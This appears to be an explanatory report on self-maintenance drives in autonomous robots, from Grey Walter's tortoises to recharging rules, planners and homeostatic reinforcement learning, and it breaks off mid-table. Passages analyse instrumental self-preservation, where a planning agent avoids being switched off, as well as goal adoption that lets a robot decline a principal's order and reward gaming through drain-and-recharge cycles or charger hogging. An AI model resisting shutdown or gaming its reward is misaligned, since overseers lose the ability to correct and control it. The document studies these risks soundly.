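# Self-maintenance drives in autonomous robots: why they are built in and when they conflict with oversight

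## What a self-maintenance drive is

A self-maintenance drive is a tendency that a designer builds into a robot or software agent so that it keeps itself powered, undamaged and working without being instructed to. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops cleaning to return to its charging dock has such a drive. Engineers add these drives to save people work and to protect expensive equipment. But a machine that acts to keep itself running could also, under some conditions, act against a person who wants it to stop. When this happens depends on how the drive works and where it came from.

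The British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two such machines, Elmer and Elsie, at his home in Bristol. He called these small, wheeled robots tortoises because each had a shell. The University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive* dates the work to between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, but the Otago Daily Times had already reported a toy tortoise of Walter's in February 1948, in *American Brain Expert’s Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*. In 1951 his technician at the Burden Neurological Institute, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six sturdier ones. The names Elmer and Elsie come from "ELectroMEchanical Robots, Light-Sensitive with Internal and External stability". The "internal stability" was a scheme for keeping the battery charged.

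### The recharging scheme

*The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), by the roboticist Owen Holland, gives the most detailed account of how the tortoises worked, drawing on Walter's unpublished notes and circuit diagrams. The single front wheel both drove and steered. A shrouded photocell sat above it on the same spindle, so light reached the cell only from the direction the wheel pointed. One motor drove the wheel and another rotated the whole spindle. The photocell's signal went through two vacuum tubes, the amplifiers used before transistors, and each tube controlled a relay (an electrically operated switch). Each relay powered the steering motor when off and the driving motor when on. The first relay drew its current through a headlamp and a resistor, so it could run a motor at only about half speed. The second had a direct supply and could run a motor at full speed.

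| Light on the photocell | Battery | First relay | Second relay | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Any | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Slow loops, scanning the room |
| Moderate | Any | On | On | Full speed | Off | Runs towards the light |
| Bright | Full | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Swerves away |
| Bright | Low (the intended effect) | On | On | Full speed | Off | Runs right up to the lamp |

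In the dark, the first valve conducted strongly, which held its relay on and kept the voltage reaching the second valve too low to switch on the second relay. Moderate light lowered the voltage on the first valve's control electrode, so the valve passed less current, though still enough to hold its relay on, and its output voltage rose. That rise made the second valve conduct and switch on its relay, so the scanning stopped and the tortoise moved towards the light. Bright light lowered the control voltage further, until the first valve could no longer hold its relay on. Current then went to the steering motor as well, and the tortoise veered off.

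The battery's charge affected this last step. Holland explains that the tortoise's gain, the factor by which its amplifier magnified a signal, fell as its batteries ran down. A lamp strong enough to make the first relay drop out on a fresh battery could not do so on a weak one, so the tortoise stayed in its moderate-light state and kept going. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would turn away from the lamp at the entrance, but one with a low battery would drive in, and the charger would disable its movement until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again, and it would leave.

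No part of this circuit measured the battery. The steering rule stayed the same, but falling power changed the brightness at which light counted as too bright.

*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online circuit analysis of the 1951 machines, reprints a magazine article from that year in which K. H. Fletcher offered a rival explanation. He wrote that the relay did drop out in bright light, but a weak battery could not supply enough current for the steering motor to turn the wheel, so the tortoise carried on into the hutch. kube-dojo's *The Analog Bottleneck*, a secondary history, gives a third explanation, that the amplifier became hypersensitive as the battery ran down. This looks like a mistake, because extra sensitivity in the circuit described above would have made the tortoise swerve away sooner.

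### Did it work?

Holland found no record that the full cycle ever ran with complete success, although Walter described it in *Scientific American* in 1950 as something the machines did. A BBC newsreel from about the same time reported that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail. Popular histories still repeat the claim, and IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba’s Ancestor* states it as fact.

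The newsreel is weak evidence. Holland examined the film and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the shot of it heading straight to the hutch. Part of the film runs at double speed, and one tortoise's obstacle response does not work at all.

The still photographs are better evidence. Walter's group fixed candles to the tortoises' backs and took long exposures, so that each flame traced the robot's path. Two of these pictures show Elsie finding her way into the hutch. They establish that a tortoise could home on the lamp, but not that its battery level affected this behavior, and their caption described only "simple goal-seeking". The photographs also leave it uncertain whether the tortoises avoided bright light. Another picture shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, which Walter's group interpreted as avoidance of excessive brightness, but Holland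 points out that approach and ordinary scanning could have produced the same track. The scheme requires a tortoise to avoid the lamp when its battery is full and stop avoiding it when the battery is low, and no surviving picture shows that change.

According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, nobody observed the effect in the one 1951 machine that researchers later restored in Bristol, and the modern replicas have not reproduced it either. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the hardware has changed. *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6* (2015), a history of the restored machine, records that Brunel University replaced its lead-acid battery with ordinary D-cells in 1985, and the restorers left the new battery holder in place. The replicas have modern motors, because the originals needed constant skilled attention. If Fletcher was right that a feeble steering motor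 caused the effect, a replica with a better motor is unlikely to show it. The circuit analysis suggests that the effect may need only fine adjustment of the relay contacts and the right level of background light. The restored machine, which had been Walter's own, carried a spanner for adjusting those contacts.

In his 1953 book *The Living Brain*, Walter conceded that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of power while searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never a charger. Walter most likely designed a genuine recharging drive and got the light-seeking part to work. The part that depended on the battery may have worked occasionally, but nobody has demonstrated that it did.

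### Terms

The design is still a good specimen, whatever its reliability, because it contains a drive and almost nothing else.

A *principal* is the person or organisation that a robot or agent acts for and should take instructions from. An *assigned goal* is a goal that a principal gives it for a particular job. The tortoises had no assigned goal. Margaret Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* explains that Walter meant them as models of very simple nervous systems. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) remarked that a second photocell would make the machine a better "self-directing missile" but a worse "animal". A missile is close to the opposite of a tortoise, because it has an assigned goal and does not need to recharge.

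A *drive* is a tendency that stays active whether or not anyone has made a request. Many drives regulate a quantity inside the machine, such as battery charge or temperature. The *set point* is the value that satisfies the drive, and the *deficit* is the quantity's distance from that value. For a tortoise in the hutch, the set point was a full battery, because that was when the charger released it. Outside the hutch, the circuit had no separate signal for the deficit, which acted only through its effect on the valves or the motor. A present-day robot vacuum cleaner represents these quantities explicitly. Suppose its set point is 100 per cent charge and it turns for home at 15 per cent. The deficit is then 85 percentage points, and a line of software compares the charge reading with a stored threshold. In both machines, the threshold that starts the behaviour differs from the set point that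 ends it. Without that difference, the tortoise would have kept leaving and re-entering the hutch.

### Four kinds of self-maintenance

The most familiar self-maintenance drive is recharging, as when a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock. The others protect something besides the energy supply.

Damage avoidance keeps the machine away from harmful conditions, or stops it working when it meets them. For example, a phone shuts itself down when it overheats. The tortoises' response to collisions was similar but cruder. A knock displaced the shell and closed a contact, which connected the second valve's output to the first valve's input. This turned the amplifier into an oscillator, and the two relays switched back and forth about once a second, so the machine alternately pushed and turned until it was clear. Meanwhile, no light could attract it. The tortoises also swerved away from bright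 lamps, which Walter points out in his operating notes keeps them from ending up like a moth in a candle. In the recharging scheme, then, a low battery was supposed to suspend one protective response so that another could take effect.

Repair restores a part that has already stopped working properly. A simple household example is an inkjet printer that runs a cleaning cycle on its own clogged nozzles. The tortoises could not repair themselves, and people did all their maintenance.

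Protection against interference guards the machine against someone or something trying to alter, disable or take it. Antivirus software, for example, commonly blocks other programs from switching it off, because malicious software often tries to. One newspaper claimed that Walter's tortoises would give an electric shock if disturbed when they were not "playful", but the circuit Holland describes could not have delivered one. Of the four kinds, this one is the most likely to conflict with oversight, since the antivirus program must tell an intruder from its owner and may treat an owner who has lost the password as an intruder.

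### Built in, or worked out from the task

In all of these examples, a designer built the drive in on purpose. An agent without such a drive can also come to protect itself, because staying on helps it complete its task. This is usually called *instrumental self-preservation*, where "instrumental" means that survival is a means to something else.

A delivery robot carrying a parcel across a large building may turn aside to charge when its battery runs low, for either of two reasons. Its software may contain a rule that sends it to the dock whenever charge falls below 20 per cent. Or it may have no such rule, only a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. The parcel will not arrive if the battery dies on the way, so the planner includes a stop to charge. The behaviour looks the same in both cases unless someone cancels the delivery. The robot with the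 rule then still goes to the dock, but the robot with only a planner does not, unless another task requires charging.

Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, is an example of a built-in self-maintenance drive. *Instrumental convergence* concerns the derived kind. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, including staying switched on.

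The two kinds call for different precautions from a person who wants to switch the machine off. An engineer can find the rule behind a built-in drive, read its threshold, and change or remove it. A built-in drive also acts only when something triggers it, although it can still be a nuisance. Walter's tortoises had an on-off lever at the back, and a hand that knocked the shell while reaching for it would have triggered the same collision response as a chair leg. The machine might then have moved away from the person trying to stop it. But that response had no connection with the lever, so the machine would not have resisted anyone who reached the lever without touching the shell.

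When a robot's self-preservation derives from its task, it can extend to avoiding being switched off. Being switched off prevents a delivery as surely as a flat battery does, and an agent that can foresee both might plan around both. The engineer can't remove this behavior by deleting a survival rule, because nobody wrote one. The engineer would have to change the task, how the agent evaluates being switched off, or what it can do about it.

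A single robot can have both a built-in self-maintenance drive and self-maintenance behavior that comes from planning. For example, a delivery robot with a built-in drive to keep its battery full, and a planner to serve that drive, may develop behavior its designer never specified, such as avoiding every errand that takes it far from the dock.

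## How an internal need becomes a goal

A battery reading affects a robot's behavior only when the robot uses it to choose an action. Designers can build this in several ways, which differ in how much the need influences the robot's work. In some robots a low battery interrupts the assigned goal, while in others it only changes how the robot pursues that goal.

### Thresholds and dithering

The most common method is a fixed threshold, like the robot vacuum cleaner's. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) describes this as a standard approach in research and commercial robots. Some designs use a timer instead and send the robot home a set time after its last charge. A timer is easier to build but less accurate, because the designer has to estimate how fast the battery drains.

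A robot that uses a single charge threshold to decide both when to dock and when to leave switches rapidly between the two, which roboticists call *dithering*. Suppose a vacuum cleaner docks when its charge falls to 15 per cent and leaves when its charge rises above 15 per cent. After a minute on the dock it reads 16 and drives off, and a minute later it reads 15 and turns back. Imperfect sensing makes dithering worse. A battery's voltage sags while the motors run and recovers when they stop, so a robot that estimates its charge from voltage can cross the threshold just by standing still.

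Designers usually prevent rapid switching between charging and working through *hysteresis*, which means setting the battery level at which charging stops well above the level at which it starts. The robot then has plenty of charge to use before it must dock again. A minimum duration for each behaviour also prevents rapid switching. O'Brien and Arkin, in *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System*, simulated a solar-powered farm robot that had to keep charging for at least three hours once it started, and keep monitoring pests for at least thirty minutes. Other designers let the active behaviour inhibit competing ones.

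It is harder to decide how much persistence to build in. Blumberg (1996), in an MIT thesis on animated creatures and intelligent devices, listed "the right amount" of persistence among five key problems in making them behave convincingly. A robot with too little persistence starts dithering again, while one with too much becomes unresponsive. With two hours of compulsory charging left, it will ignore anything urgent that comes up unless the designer has provided for exceptions. An order from a principal should presumably be one of those exceptions, but a programmer who adds the three-hour rule only to stop the dithering may not think of it.

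A fixed threshold is also the same wherever the robot is. A charge of 15 per cent is enough beside the dock but may be too little at the far end of the building. With the threshold set at 15 per cent, a robot at 20 per cent will drive past a free charger and come back later. The best time to recharge depends on the value of the robot's work, but even without that information, a robot can do better than a fixed threshold by comparing its needs with the opportunities around it.

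### Weighing a need against an opportunity

In 1997, Emmet Spier and the animal behaviour researcher David McFarland published the best-known rule for choosing which need a robot acts on. The robot multiplies each need's deficit by the strength of a *cue*, a sensor reading that indicates how readily it could satisfy that need from where it is. It then acts on the need with the highest product.

A robot might be low on charge and also running hot. Its energy deficit is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the charger is far away and gives a cue of 0.3. Its cooling deficit is 0.3, but a shaded spot is close by and gives a cue of 0.8. Multiplying each deficit by its cue gives 0.18 for charging and 0.24 for cooling, so the robot cools down first, even though its energy deficit is twice as large.

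In a 2010 thesis on robots that must earn and find their own fuel, Wawerla traces the rule to a 1976 analysis by Sibly and McFarland. They treated an animal's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each internal variable, such as energy or temperature. Lethal limits surround the space, and the animal must act to keep the point inside them. Sibly and McFarland argued that the penalty for a deficit should rise more and more steeply as the deficit grows, and they used the square of the deficit for mathematical convenience.

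The multiplication follows from that choice. Let the two deficits be a and b, so that the total cost is a² + b². If the animal can reduce a at rate r and b at rate s, then reducing a lowers the cost at a rate of 2ar, and reducing b lowers it at a rate of 2bs. To lower the total cost as quickly as possible, the animal should therefore compare ar with bs, the deficit times the rate for each need. Sibly and McFarland split the rate into the availability of a resource and its accessibility, the speed at which the animal can consume it, while the robot version merges both into the cue.

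The rule assumes that the deficits are comparable, but nothing in the machine guarantees this. Wawerla asks whether he is better off if he drinks the half litre of water he is short of but warms up by one degree in the process. The internal variables alone are not enough to settle this. In the robot example, which need comes first depends on the scale the designer chose. Suppose the machine is 12 degrees above its ideal temperature and the designer sets the danger point at 40 degrees above it. The cooling deficit is then 12/40, or 0.3. If the designer sets the danger point at 60 degrees instead, the deficit drops to 0.2 and the product to 0.16, so the robot goes to the charger first.

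The rule also has a problem when the robot can't see a charger, because the cue is then zero, and so is the product, however empty the battery. McFarland and Spier fixed this in real robots by adding an "ambient cue", a small permanent value that represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere. If the energy deficit in the example rose to 0.95 with no charger in view, the ambient cue would have to exceed about 0.25 before the robot would search for a charger instead of going to the nearby shade.

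Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, calculate the strength of a motivation as deficit + (deficit × cue × α), where α sets how much opportunities count. Because the deficit is also added on its own, the motivation does not fall to zero when there is no cue. They used the formula on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with two simulated needs, for which red balls served as food and green balls as drink. Each deficit rose by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. Starting from deficits of 20, it had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find both resources, and each "bite" took 10 points off a deficit.

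The choice of rule changes what the hot, hungry robot does:

| Rule | Score for charging | Score for cooling | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deficit | 0.60 | 0.30 | Charge |
| Strongest cue | 0.30 | 0.80 | Cool |
| Deficit times cue | 0.18 | 0.24 | Cool |
| Lewis and Cañamero, α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | Charge |
| Lewis and Cañamero, α = 10 | 2.40 | 2.70 | Cool |

The two scores in their formula are equal at α = 5. Below that value the robot attends mainly to its needs, and above it mainly to what is in front of it. In some of the experiments, a simulated pleasure hormone raised α when the robot's interaction with its surroundings improved, for instance when it began to eat, and then faded. A robot that had just found food became more responsive to the resources in view. Lewis and Cañamero report that pleasure helped the robot keep its variables within limits, and that even pleasure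 unconnected with any need had some value.

Spier and McFarland tested the simple product rule in simulation against four alternatives, varying the range of the sensors and the distribution of resources, and reported that it did very well in every condition. Only one alternative ever beat it, and only with twenty scattered resources and a short sensor range. That strategy estimated the cost of each option and took the closest resource when the one it needed was out of sight. Wawerla, looking at the same graphs, adds that this strategy did about as well as the product rule overall, and that always taking the nearest resource worked remarkably well for such a crude method. Going for the largest deficit did badly. So a fair part of the product rule's success probably comes from favoring nearby resources.

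### Looking ahead

Wawerla and Vaughan object that the rule is purely reactive, with no planning and no allowance for what the robot loses by switching behaviours.

In the running example, the robot's cooling deficit shrinks while it stands in the shade. If the cues stay constant, the product for cooling falls below 0.18 once the deficit drops under 0.225, and the robot leaves for the charger with only a quarter of the cooling done. It will not turn back at once, because the charging cue gets stronger as the robot approaches. But it will have to make another trip to finish cooling, and the rule does not include the time or energy that trip takes.

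Full planning is one remedy. O'Brien and Arkin tried a less demanding one, keeping the reactive structure and feeding it forecasts. Their robot computed an activation level for each behaviour and ran the behaviour with the highest. The level for charging gave a weight of 0.6 to the fraction of battery charge that was missing and 0.4 to sunlight. A "rest" behaviour had a constant activation of 0.5, so charging could start only when its own level exceeded 0.5.

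With these numbers, and leaving aside forecasts and the robot's monitoring duties, the battery level at which the robot starts charging depends on sunlight. At night the sunlight term is almost zero, and charging takes priority over rest only when the battery falls below about 17 per cent. In full sun the term contributes 0.4, and the robot starts charging at any level below about 83 per cent.

O'Brien and Arkin then used the forecasts to compare charging now with charging later in the next 24 hours, and this comparison replaced some or all of the current sunlight reading. They tested the robot in a simulated field, where it had to detect when an aphid-like pest passed a critical level. Its battery lasted 90 minutes on the move or seven days at rest. They ran 20 trials at each of six settings, from no reliance on forecasts to complete reliance. When forecasts made up 40 per cent or more of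 the sunlight term, the robot collected over 10 per cent more energy per minute of charging. On one day it began to charge early, in weaker sun and with about 5 per cent more battery than the version without forecasts, because bad weather was coming.

Forecasts of the pest population also helped, though less clearly. In one version of the monitoring behaviour, relying fully on them cut the energy spent on monitoring by 24 per cent with no significant change in how soon the robot detected the outbreak. In a second version, the average detection time fell by more than half, but the results varied so much between trials that the difference was not statistically significant. O'Brien and Arkin created artificial weather forecasts by adding random error to real sunlight records, with a typical error of 30 per cent one day ahead, so a robot in the field would need forecasts about that accurate to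 achieve the same gain in charging.

### Needs that change how a robot moves

All of these rules pick one behaviour and suspend the others, but a need can also influence a robot without suspending any behaviour. Arkin, in *Motivation and Emotion in Behavior-Based Robots*, holds that motivations work by changing the parameters of behaviours that are already running. He applied the idea to robots ranging from six-legged walkers to humanoids. His earlier work, from the late 1980s, did this with fuel and temperature through *homeostatic control*, which acts to bring internal variables back to their set points and then stops.

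In Arkin's robots, several simple movement behaviours run at once. One pulls the robot towards its destination and another pushes it away from obstacles. Each behaviour produces an arrow with a direction and a length. The software multiplies each arrow by a weight and adds the results, and the robot follows the sum. Under homeostatic control, the robot's internal readings can adjust the weights.

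Suppose the destination lies straight ahead, so the first arrow is 1 unit forward. An obstacle slightly to one side produces an arrow of 0.2 units backward and 0.6 sideways. With both weights at 1, the sum is 0.8 forward and 0.6 sideways, and the robot turns about 37 degrees away from the destination. If low fuel halves the weight on avoiding obstacles, the sum becomes 0.9 forward and 0.3 sideways, and the robot turns only about 18 degrees. This shorter path saves energy but passes closer to the obstacle, at some risk of a collision. Walter's tortoises were similarly meant to lose their aversion to bright light when their batteries ran low.

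The robot's destination has not changed, so an observer would never see it abandon its errand to look after itself. This is an advantage if the aim is to keep the robot on its assigned goal, but it also makes the drive harder to spot, because the only sign of it is a slightly different path.

Luc Steels used a related design for robots in Brussels that operated in an arena with a charging station. Six sets of rules ran in parallel, each adding to or subtracting from the wheel speeds. According to Wawerla, one rule slowed the wheels in proportion to the energy available, so the robot halted at the charger without a separate decision to stop. It drove off once its batteries had enough charge, or when other devices in the arena drew so much power that the supply dropped.

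Blending is known to fail when two goals lie in different directions. If the charger is to the left and the destination to the right, and both pull equally, the sum of the two arrows points between them and the robot heads for neither. Adding arrows works well for adjustments of degree, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. But the robot must either recharge now or finish the delivery first, so it needs a way to choose between them.

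### Needs that become explicit goals

A planner needs a goal that states a condition to bring about, such as "battery at 90 per cent or more", so it can't use "low on energy". In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe illustrate this distinction between motivations and goals with greed. Greed is a motivation because it doesn't specify a particular state of affairs, but it might give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Similarly, a robot's need for energy can give rise to the goal of being at the charger.

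In the usual design, which Norman and Long described in 1995, every motivation has a numerical strength. The strength of the energy motivation rises as the battery drains and falls as it charges. When the strength crosses a threshold, the software creates a goal to recharge and passes it to the planner. The planner may schedule the charging for later or combine it with an errand in the same part of the building, whereas crossing the threshold in a robot vacuum cleaner triggers a fixed response.

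Luck and colleagues define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals in this way, though the mechanism doesn't depend on that definition. Their treatment of goals that come from outside matters more for control. In their account, an autonomous agent can decide whether to adopt another agent's goal, and does so to further its own ends. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes the transfer of a goal between agents as a subtle process that depends on the nature of both. If a designer applied this scheme unchanged to a robot with a principal, an instruction would be one more candidate goal, and the robot's motivations would determine whether the robot pursued it. The designer could avoid this by making obedience a motivation that always outranks the rest, or by sending orders through a channel that bypasses the motivations.

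The MADbot project applied motivations to a planetary rover. *MADbot* (Coddington et al., 2005) justifies this by arguing that although people generally build autonomous systems to carry out tasks set from outside, a system left on its own for a long period must also react to its environment and create its own goals. *Motivations for MADbot* (Coddington, 2006) uses a simulated Mars rover domain to compare two designs. One keeps the motivations in a separate module that creates goals and passes them to the planner, and the other writes the motivations into the planner's model of the world.

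The two designs handle a long drive differently. Suppose the rover has 50 per cent charge, a trip to a rock will use 40 percentage points, and the energy motivation creates a goal when the charge drops to 20 per cent. If the motivation is in a separate module, the planner sends the rover out, the charge reaches 20 per cent three quarters of the way there, and the planner has to revise a plan that the rover is already carrying out. If the planner's model includes the motivations, the planner can calculate beforehand that the rover would arrive with 10 per cent, and can schedule charging first. Including them makes the planning problem larger. An engineer may also find a drive in the planner's model harder to remove, because there is no separate module to switch off.

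A robot with many motivations can generate more goals than its planner has time to consider. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a filter that gives every potential goal an "insistence", a quick estimate of its importance and urgency, and keeps goals below a variable threshold from reaching the planner. Because the estimate has to be quick, it can be wrong, and the filter could hold back a fault warning that looked trivial.

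Explicit goals help a robot's operators because the software can record them. A log might show that the energy motivation created the goal "battery at 90 per cent" at 14:02, and an operator could delete it. But an explicit goal can also remain after the need that created it has gone. If a technician swaps in a fresh battery at 14:05 and the software does not recheck the motivation, the robot may still go to the charger.

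### Needs that a robot learns to satisfy

In all the methods so far, a designer decides how the robot responds to a deficit. The robot can instead learn how to respond through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer specifies the reward but not the behaviour.

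In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to derive the reward from internal needs. Their *homeostatic reinforcement learning* starts with a function that measures how far the internal variables are from their set points. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the function's value. Charging therefore brings a larger reward when a robot's battery is low than when it is nearly full.

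For a single battery, suppose the set point is 100 and the function is the squared gap divided by 100. At 40 per cent charge the gap is 60, so the function equals 36, and at 60 per cent it equals 16. Charging from 40 to 60 therefore gives a reward of 20. Charging from 80 to 100 takes the same amount of electricity but gives a reward of only 4, because the function falls from 4 to 0.

These are the same squares that Sibly and McFarland used, and for a small step the reward is proportional to the deficit times the charge gained. A robot that looked only one step ahead would therefore behave much like one following the cue-times-deficit rule. A robot that learns also estimates what comes afterwards. If it has often left the shade half cooled and had to make a second trip, it can learn to stay longer, which a robot following the reactive rule can't do.

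The drive is also bounded. Charging from empty to full earns 100 in total, and after that there is nothing more to gain. If the battery could reach 110, the gap would be 10, the function would rise to 1, and the robot would lose a point. The robot also can't gain by draining its battery in order to recharge. Dropping from 100 to 80 loses 4 points, and recharging earns 4 back. The cycle ends in a small net loss because reinforcement learning normally applies a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 and one step between the two events, the cycle yields −4 + 3.6, a loss of 0.4. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with discounting, an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points.

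This depends on subtracting the losses. If the designer rewarded charging but forgot to penalise discharging, the robot would gain 4 points from every such cycle and could learn to drain its battery just to recharge it.

Because of the bound, a fully charged robot can expect a future total of at most zero from this reward, so it loses nothing if its rewards simply end when someone switches it off. At 60 per cent charge it can still collect up to 16 points, so it has a reason to reach the charger before it is switched off. These results change if the designer scores being off as a large deficit, or adds a reward for assigned work that can accumulate without limit.

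The ceiling limits how much charge is worth having, but not how the robot gets it. If another robot often occupies the only charger, a robot that learns may find that it can keep its deficits lower by parking there early and staying. Nobody would have programmed that behaviour, and it would not be apparent from the reward formula.

Experiments show that the link between need and reward strongly affects what an agent learns. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) used an actor-critic, a learning program in which one part estimates future reward and the other adjusts the choice of actions. They made the value of a reward depend on the agent's internal state and tested the agent in environments with different distributions of resources. The way the agent processed reward strongly influenced how well its cycles of behaviour adapted.

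Learning may be too slow, though, for a robot with an almost empty battery. In Steels's simulation of his Brussels arena, which Wawerla also describes, the robot tried out a new link between a sensor and a behaviour, recorded its highest and lowest battery levels over a short trial, and kept the link if the midpoint was higher than before. Andreas Birk objected that this was far too slow to deal with immediate danger. He proposed a faster signal, the robot's rate of energy use, which rises when it pushes against an obstacle and falls when it makes contact with a charger. Wawerla found no results for this version and could not tell whether anyone had tested it. A designer who relies on learning would therefore be wise to keep a fixed low-battery threshold as a backup for when a mistake would leave the robot stranded.

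## When recharging serves the robot's owner

A robot usually can't work while it is charging. Its owner bought it to work, so charging is worthwhile only for the work it makes possible. How much charging is justified depends on how long it takes, how far away the charger is and how urgently the owner needs the work.

### The fungus eater

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda posed this problem in the early 1960s with a thought experiment about a robot called the Solitary Fungus Eater. The robot collects uranium ore on a distant planet, and the more it collects, the more reward it earns. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does, even thinking, uses up fungus, and it dies if its store runs out. According to the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Toda wanted psychologists to study complete creatures that have several things to do, instead of testing memory or perception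 in isolation.

Toda gave ore an absolute utility, meaning it has value in itself. Fungus has only an "induced" utility, which comes from the extra ore the robot can collect by eating the fungus. Fungus that will never lead to more ore is therefore worth nothing, even if it would keep the robot alive for years.

Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, finds two gaps in Toda's story. Toda set no limit on how much fungus the robot could carry, so it could gather all the fungus first and then spend the rest of its life collecting ore. He also gave the robot no reason to hurry, because a kilogram of ore collected tomorrow counted as much as a kilogram collected today.

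In 1964 Nakahara and Toda turned the story into a game with a fixed number of rounds. The robot uses one ration of fungus each round. It chooses whether to focus on uranium or fungus, but the choice matters only when both turn up, because it can then take only one. Wawerla describes a game of 31 rounds in which the robot starts with 9 rations. Each round has a 40 per cent chance of fungus, which provides 3 rations, and a 50 per cent chance of uranium.

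By this text's calculation, a robot that always prefers uranium starves before the last round about 81 per cent of the time, yet collects 9.8 pieces of uranium on average. A robot that always prefers fungus starves only about 9 per cent of the time and collects 9.0. Neither rule is the best available, but the comparison shows that a robot can starve much less often and still earn its owner slightly less. Wawerla estimates that the uranium-first robot would fall just one fungus short of surviving, but he counts what it would find over all 31 rounds, and it usually starves before the last one.

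### Robots that worked for electricity

In the Brussels robot ecosystem, the robots' work earned them only electricity. Luc Steels and David McFarland devised the ecosystem, and Steels's laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built it. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (1994) describes an arena where a charging station shared a constant power supply with several lamps in boxes. When all the lamps were fully on, they drained the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly recovered, so the robots had to keep going back. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* calls this "a kind of working task which is paid in energy".

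The robots' movements depended on two internal quantities. A low battery strengthened a robot's attraction to the blue light on the charging station. If the robot still needed energy and the station had little available, a separate motivation strengthened its attraction to the yellow light of the boxes. The robot drove towards the yellow light, hit the box, backed away as it would from any obstacle, and approached again until the lamp dimmed, all without a rule for attacking lamps.

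Steels saw that one robot might sit on the charger while another did all the knocking and ran out of power. He tried to prevent this by making the work too much for a single robot, so that a robot that left its partner without power would soon run out as well. This may not have worked as planned, because Steels also reports that the system ran with one robot as well as with two. Andreas Birk and J. Wiernik later modelled the ecosystem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player gains by leaving the work to the others but everyone is worse off if they all do so.

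Dimming the lamps was of no use to anyone outside the arena, but a designer could get useful work done the same way, by supplying power only in return for it. A robot designed only to keep its battery charged would do just enough work for that, and it would take any easier source of electricity it found.

Wawerla and Vaughan describe a 1996 experiment in which Birk's robots learned to choose between recharging and fighting off the lamps in this ecosystem, with success measured by the robots' own survivability. In *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency*, Birk (1998) combined the fast energy-use signal described earlier with a slower one that measured efficiency over whole cycles of work and recovery. He reports that a physical robot learned to avoid obstacles and recharge itself, although Wawerla found no performance figures.

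Once a robot's battery is full, survivability is the wrong measure for its owner, because the robot can get the highest possible score by staying safe, charged and idle. Survivability is a reasonable measure for an animal, or for an experiment about animals.

### A model of working and charging

To make a simulated fungus eater work quickly, Rolf Pfeifer had it lose its job if its rate of ore collection fell below a level set by its owner. Wawerla and Vaughan used a discount factor instead. In their 2008 model, a second of work done t seconds from the start earns β^t, where β is the discount factor per second. The robot is always in one of four states, shown here with the currents they used for a simulated Chatterbox, a small robot built on an iRobot base.

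| State | Battery | Duration | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Gains 2 A | The robot's choice | None |
| Driving to work | Loses 2 A | 85 s | None |
| Working | Loses 4 A | The robot's choice | 1 per second, discounted |
| Driving back | Loses 2 A | 85 s | None |

If the battery runs out away from the charger, the robot stops for good. The robot therefore has to decide when to stop working and how long to charge.

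The second decision is when to stop working. Work done now is worth more than the same work done later, so the robot should save energy only for the drive home. Wawerla and Vaughan conclude that only two stopping levels are rational. The robot can stop with exactly enough charge for the drive, which is 170 ampere-seconds here (2 A for 85 seconds), or work until the battery is empty.

To compare the two, let W be the length of a shift that leaves enough charge for the drive home, and T the length of a full cycle of working, driving, charging and driving out again. Counting from the moment work begins, one shift earns:

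(1 − β^W) / (−ln β)

Cycling for ever repeats this every T seconds, and each repeat is worth β^T times the one before. Adding them all up gives:

(1 − β^W) / (−ln β) × 1 / (1 − β^T)

Running to exhaustion earns one longer shift, where b is the extra working time that the robot gets by spending the energy for the drive home:

(1 − β^(W + b)) / (−ln β)

If the robot charges for the same length of time in both options, the initial charge and the first drive delay them equally and don't affect which is better.

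### Working until the battery dies

The Chatterbox's battery holds 2.8 ampere-hours, or 10,080 ampere-seconds. Driving out and back uses 340, which leaves 9,740 for work. At 4 A, that lasts 2,435 seconds, or about 41 minutes. A full recharge takes 5,040 seconds, so the whole cycle, including the driving, lasts 7,645 seconds, a little over two hours. If the robot doesn't save any charge for the drive home, it can work for another 42.5 seconds.

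The results below were calculated for this report from the formulas, assuming that every recharge is full. In each row, a value of 1 is what the robot would earn if it could work forever without a break, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Discount factor per second | Delay that halves the value of work | Cycling for ever | Running to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 38.5 minutes | 0.577 | 0.524 |
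| 0.999 | 11.5 minutes | 0.913 | 0.916 |

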